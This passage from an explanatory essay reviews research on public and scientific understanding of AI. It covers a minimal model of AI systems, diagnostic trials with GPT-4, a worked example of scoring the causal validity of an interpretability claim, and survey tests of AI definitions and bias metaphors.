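The product must have saved the allergy and then added it to the context, so deleting the profile entry should stop this from happening again. But if the company also kept a log of the conversation and trained a later model on it, some trace could end up in that model's weights, where it is much harder to remove. The minimal model helps you decide what to delete, which neither misconception would do.

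The first distinction is useful for judging what a system can do. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. There is no single answer to whether GPT-4 is good at diagnosis, because the result depends on how people use it.

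The fourth distinction is less neutral. Lin's minimal model includes the claim that current systems have neither human-like understanding nor conscious experience, yet Lin concludes that the framework doesn't settle whether they genuinely understand. A reader who disagrees about consciousness can still use the other three distinctions.

Lin also uses the model to criticise scientific publishers' AI policies, with mixed success. The American Psychological Association warns that whoever runs an AI system will probably have access to what people enter. Lin objects that this treats all systems alike. The warning is sensible for someone using an ordinary online chatbot but would mislead a hospital that runs a model on its own computers.

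Lin has not tested whether people who learn the minimal model make better decisions, and clearer policies might not change much. Lin cites an analysis that found about 70 per cent of journals had adopted AI policies. The rate of AI-assisted writing at those journals was no different from the rate at journals without policies, and authors rarely disclosed it.

### What would "this neuron stores the fact" have to pass?

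Researchers need stricter standards than the public does, because they base tools and safety claims on their descriptions. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging claims about what happens inside a model, such as the claim that one neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

| Dimension | What the researcher should check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does the neuron's importance score match the measured effect of changing it? |
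| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour on questions about Ireland's capital does the neuron account for? |
| Stability | Does the result survive rewording the question and changing the settings of the method? |
| Causal validity | Is the neuron necessary, sufficient and specific to this fact? |
| Human interpretability | Do people who know about the neuron predict the model's answers better than people who don't? |

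The three parts of causal validity can be calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model normally gives "Dublin" a probability of 80 per cent. Deleting the neuron lowers this to 60 per cent, and replacing everything except the neuron with neutral values lowers it to 4 per cent. Then

necessity = 1 − 60/80 = 0.25

sufficiency = 4/80 = 0.05.

Suppose that deleting the neuron also lowers the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France by 15 points and "Madrid" as the capital of Spain by 5. Specificity is the effect on the target divided by the total effect on all the facts tested:

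specificity = 20/(20 + 15 + 5) = 0.5.

The researcher can now claim that the neuron accounts for about a quarter of the probability of "Dublin" and also contributes to the answers for other capitals. A reader of that claim wouldn't expect deleting the neuron to erase the fact.

These scores still depend on researchers' choices. A researcher who compared Dublin only with unaffected facts about football would get a specificity of 1. Barez and colleagues accept that other formulas may suit some cases better, that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources.

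None of the five dimensions tests whether "stores" is the right word. A neuron that only passes on an answer from an earlier layer could get the same scores as one that supplies the answer. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to check whether the activations reaching the neuron already contain "Dublin".

### Can a better definition help?

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies public communication, tested whether short definitions of AI change what people think it is. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Afterwards, 21 per cent said their understanding of AI had changed.

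Two definitions worked best. One described AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The other described it as something people can use to find such patterns, but that has no human-like awareness or consciousness. Both helped people understand that AI detects patterns and made them focus less on the idea of AI as sentient.

This is weak evidence that the definitions taught people how AI works. Only about 50 people read each one, and no group read nothing, so some of the change in answers may have come from answering the same questions twice. People who have just read that AI identifies patterns may also agree with that statement because they remember it. The second definition also includes a disputed claim about consciousness, so a reader who accepts the definition has adopted that view as well as learned about a technology.

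The FrameWorks Institute also found that a definition alone did not seem to be enough for people to see that AI can be biased. It warns that contrasting AI with human minds might even make AI seem objective and free of error.

### An echo and an amplifier

To address this, the institute recommends adding two metaphors: AI "echoes" the biases in its data and "amplifies" them when people use it on a large scale. It tested messages with these metaphors in surveys that included a comparison group that read no message. An echo message that mentioned the influence of powerful people led to a 6.5 per cent increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Without this point, the increase was only 1.75 per cent, which could be due to chance. A message about amplification led to a 4 per cent drop in the belief that AI is unbiased.

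Some of the effect may come from the rest of the text. The more successful echo message stated outright that the powerful have a lot of control and other people have very little. To isolate the metaphor's effect, researchers would need to compare this message with one that made the same points without the word "echo".

The institute warns that people may take the echo metaphor to mean that AI repeats the prejudices of individual programmers, so communicators should explain that the biases come from society. The echo and amplifier metaphors also compensate for each other, since an echo only repeats a sound, while an amplifier makes it louder. But the surveys tested them in separate messages, so the results don't show whether people understand more when they hear both.

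Cheng and Murthy (2026) make a similar proposal for chatbot design in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*. Because every metaphor is partial, they suggest a range of interface metaphors in place of the comparison with a person, which current interfaces strongly reinforce.

Having several metaphors also lets people choose whichever suits them. A company could compare its model to a reader when authors complain about copying, and to a tool when somebody asks who is responsible for its mistakes. One safeguard is to decide in advance which comparison to use for which question. A government office, for example, could treat a model as a library when deciding whether to credit a source, and as a new employee when deciding which files it may open.
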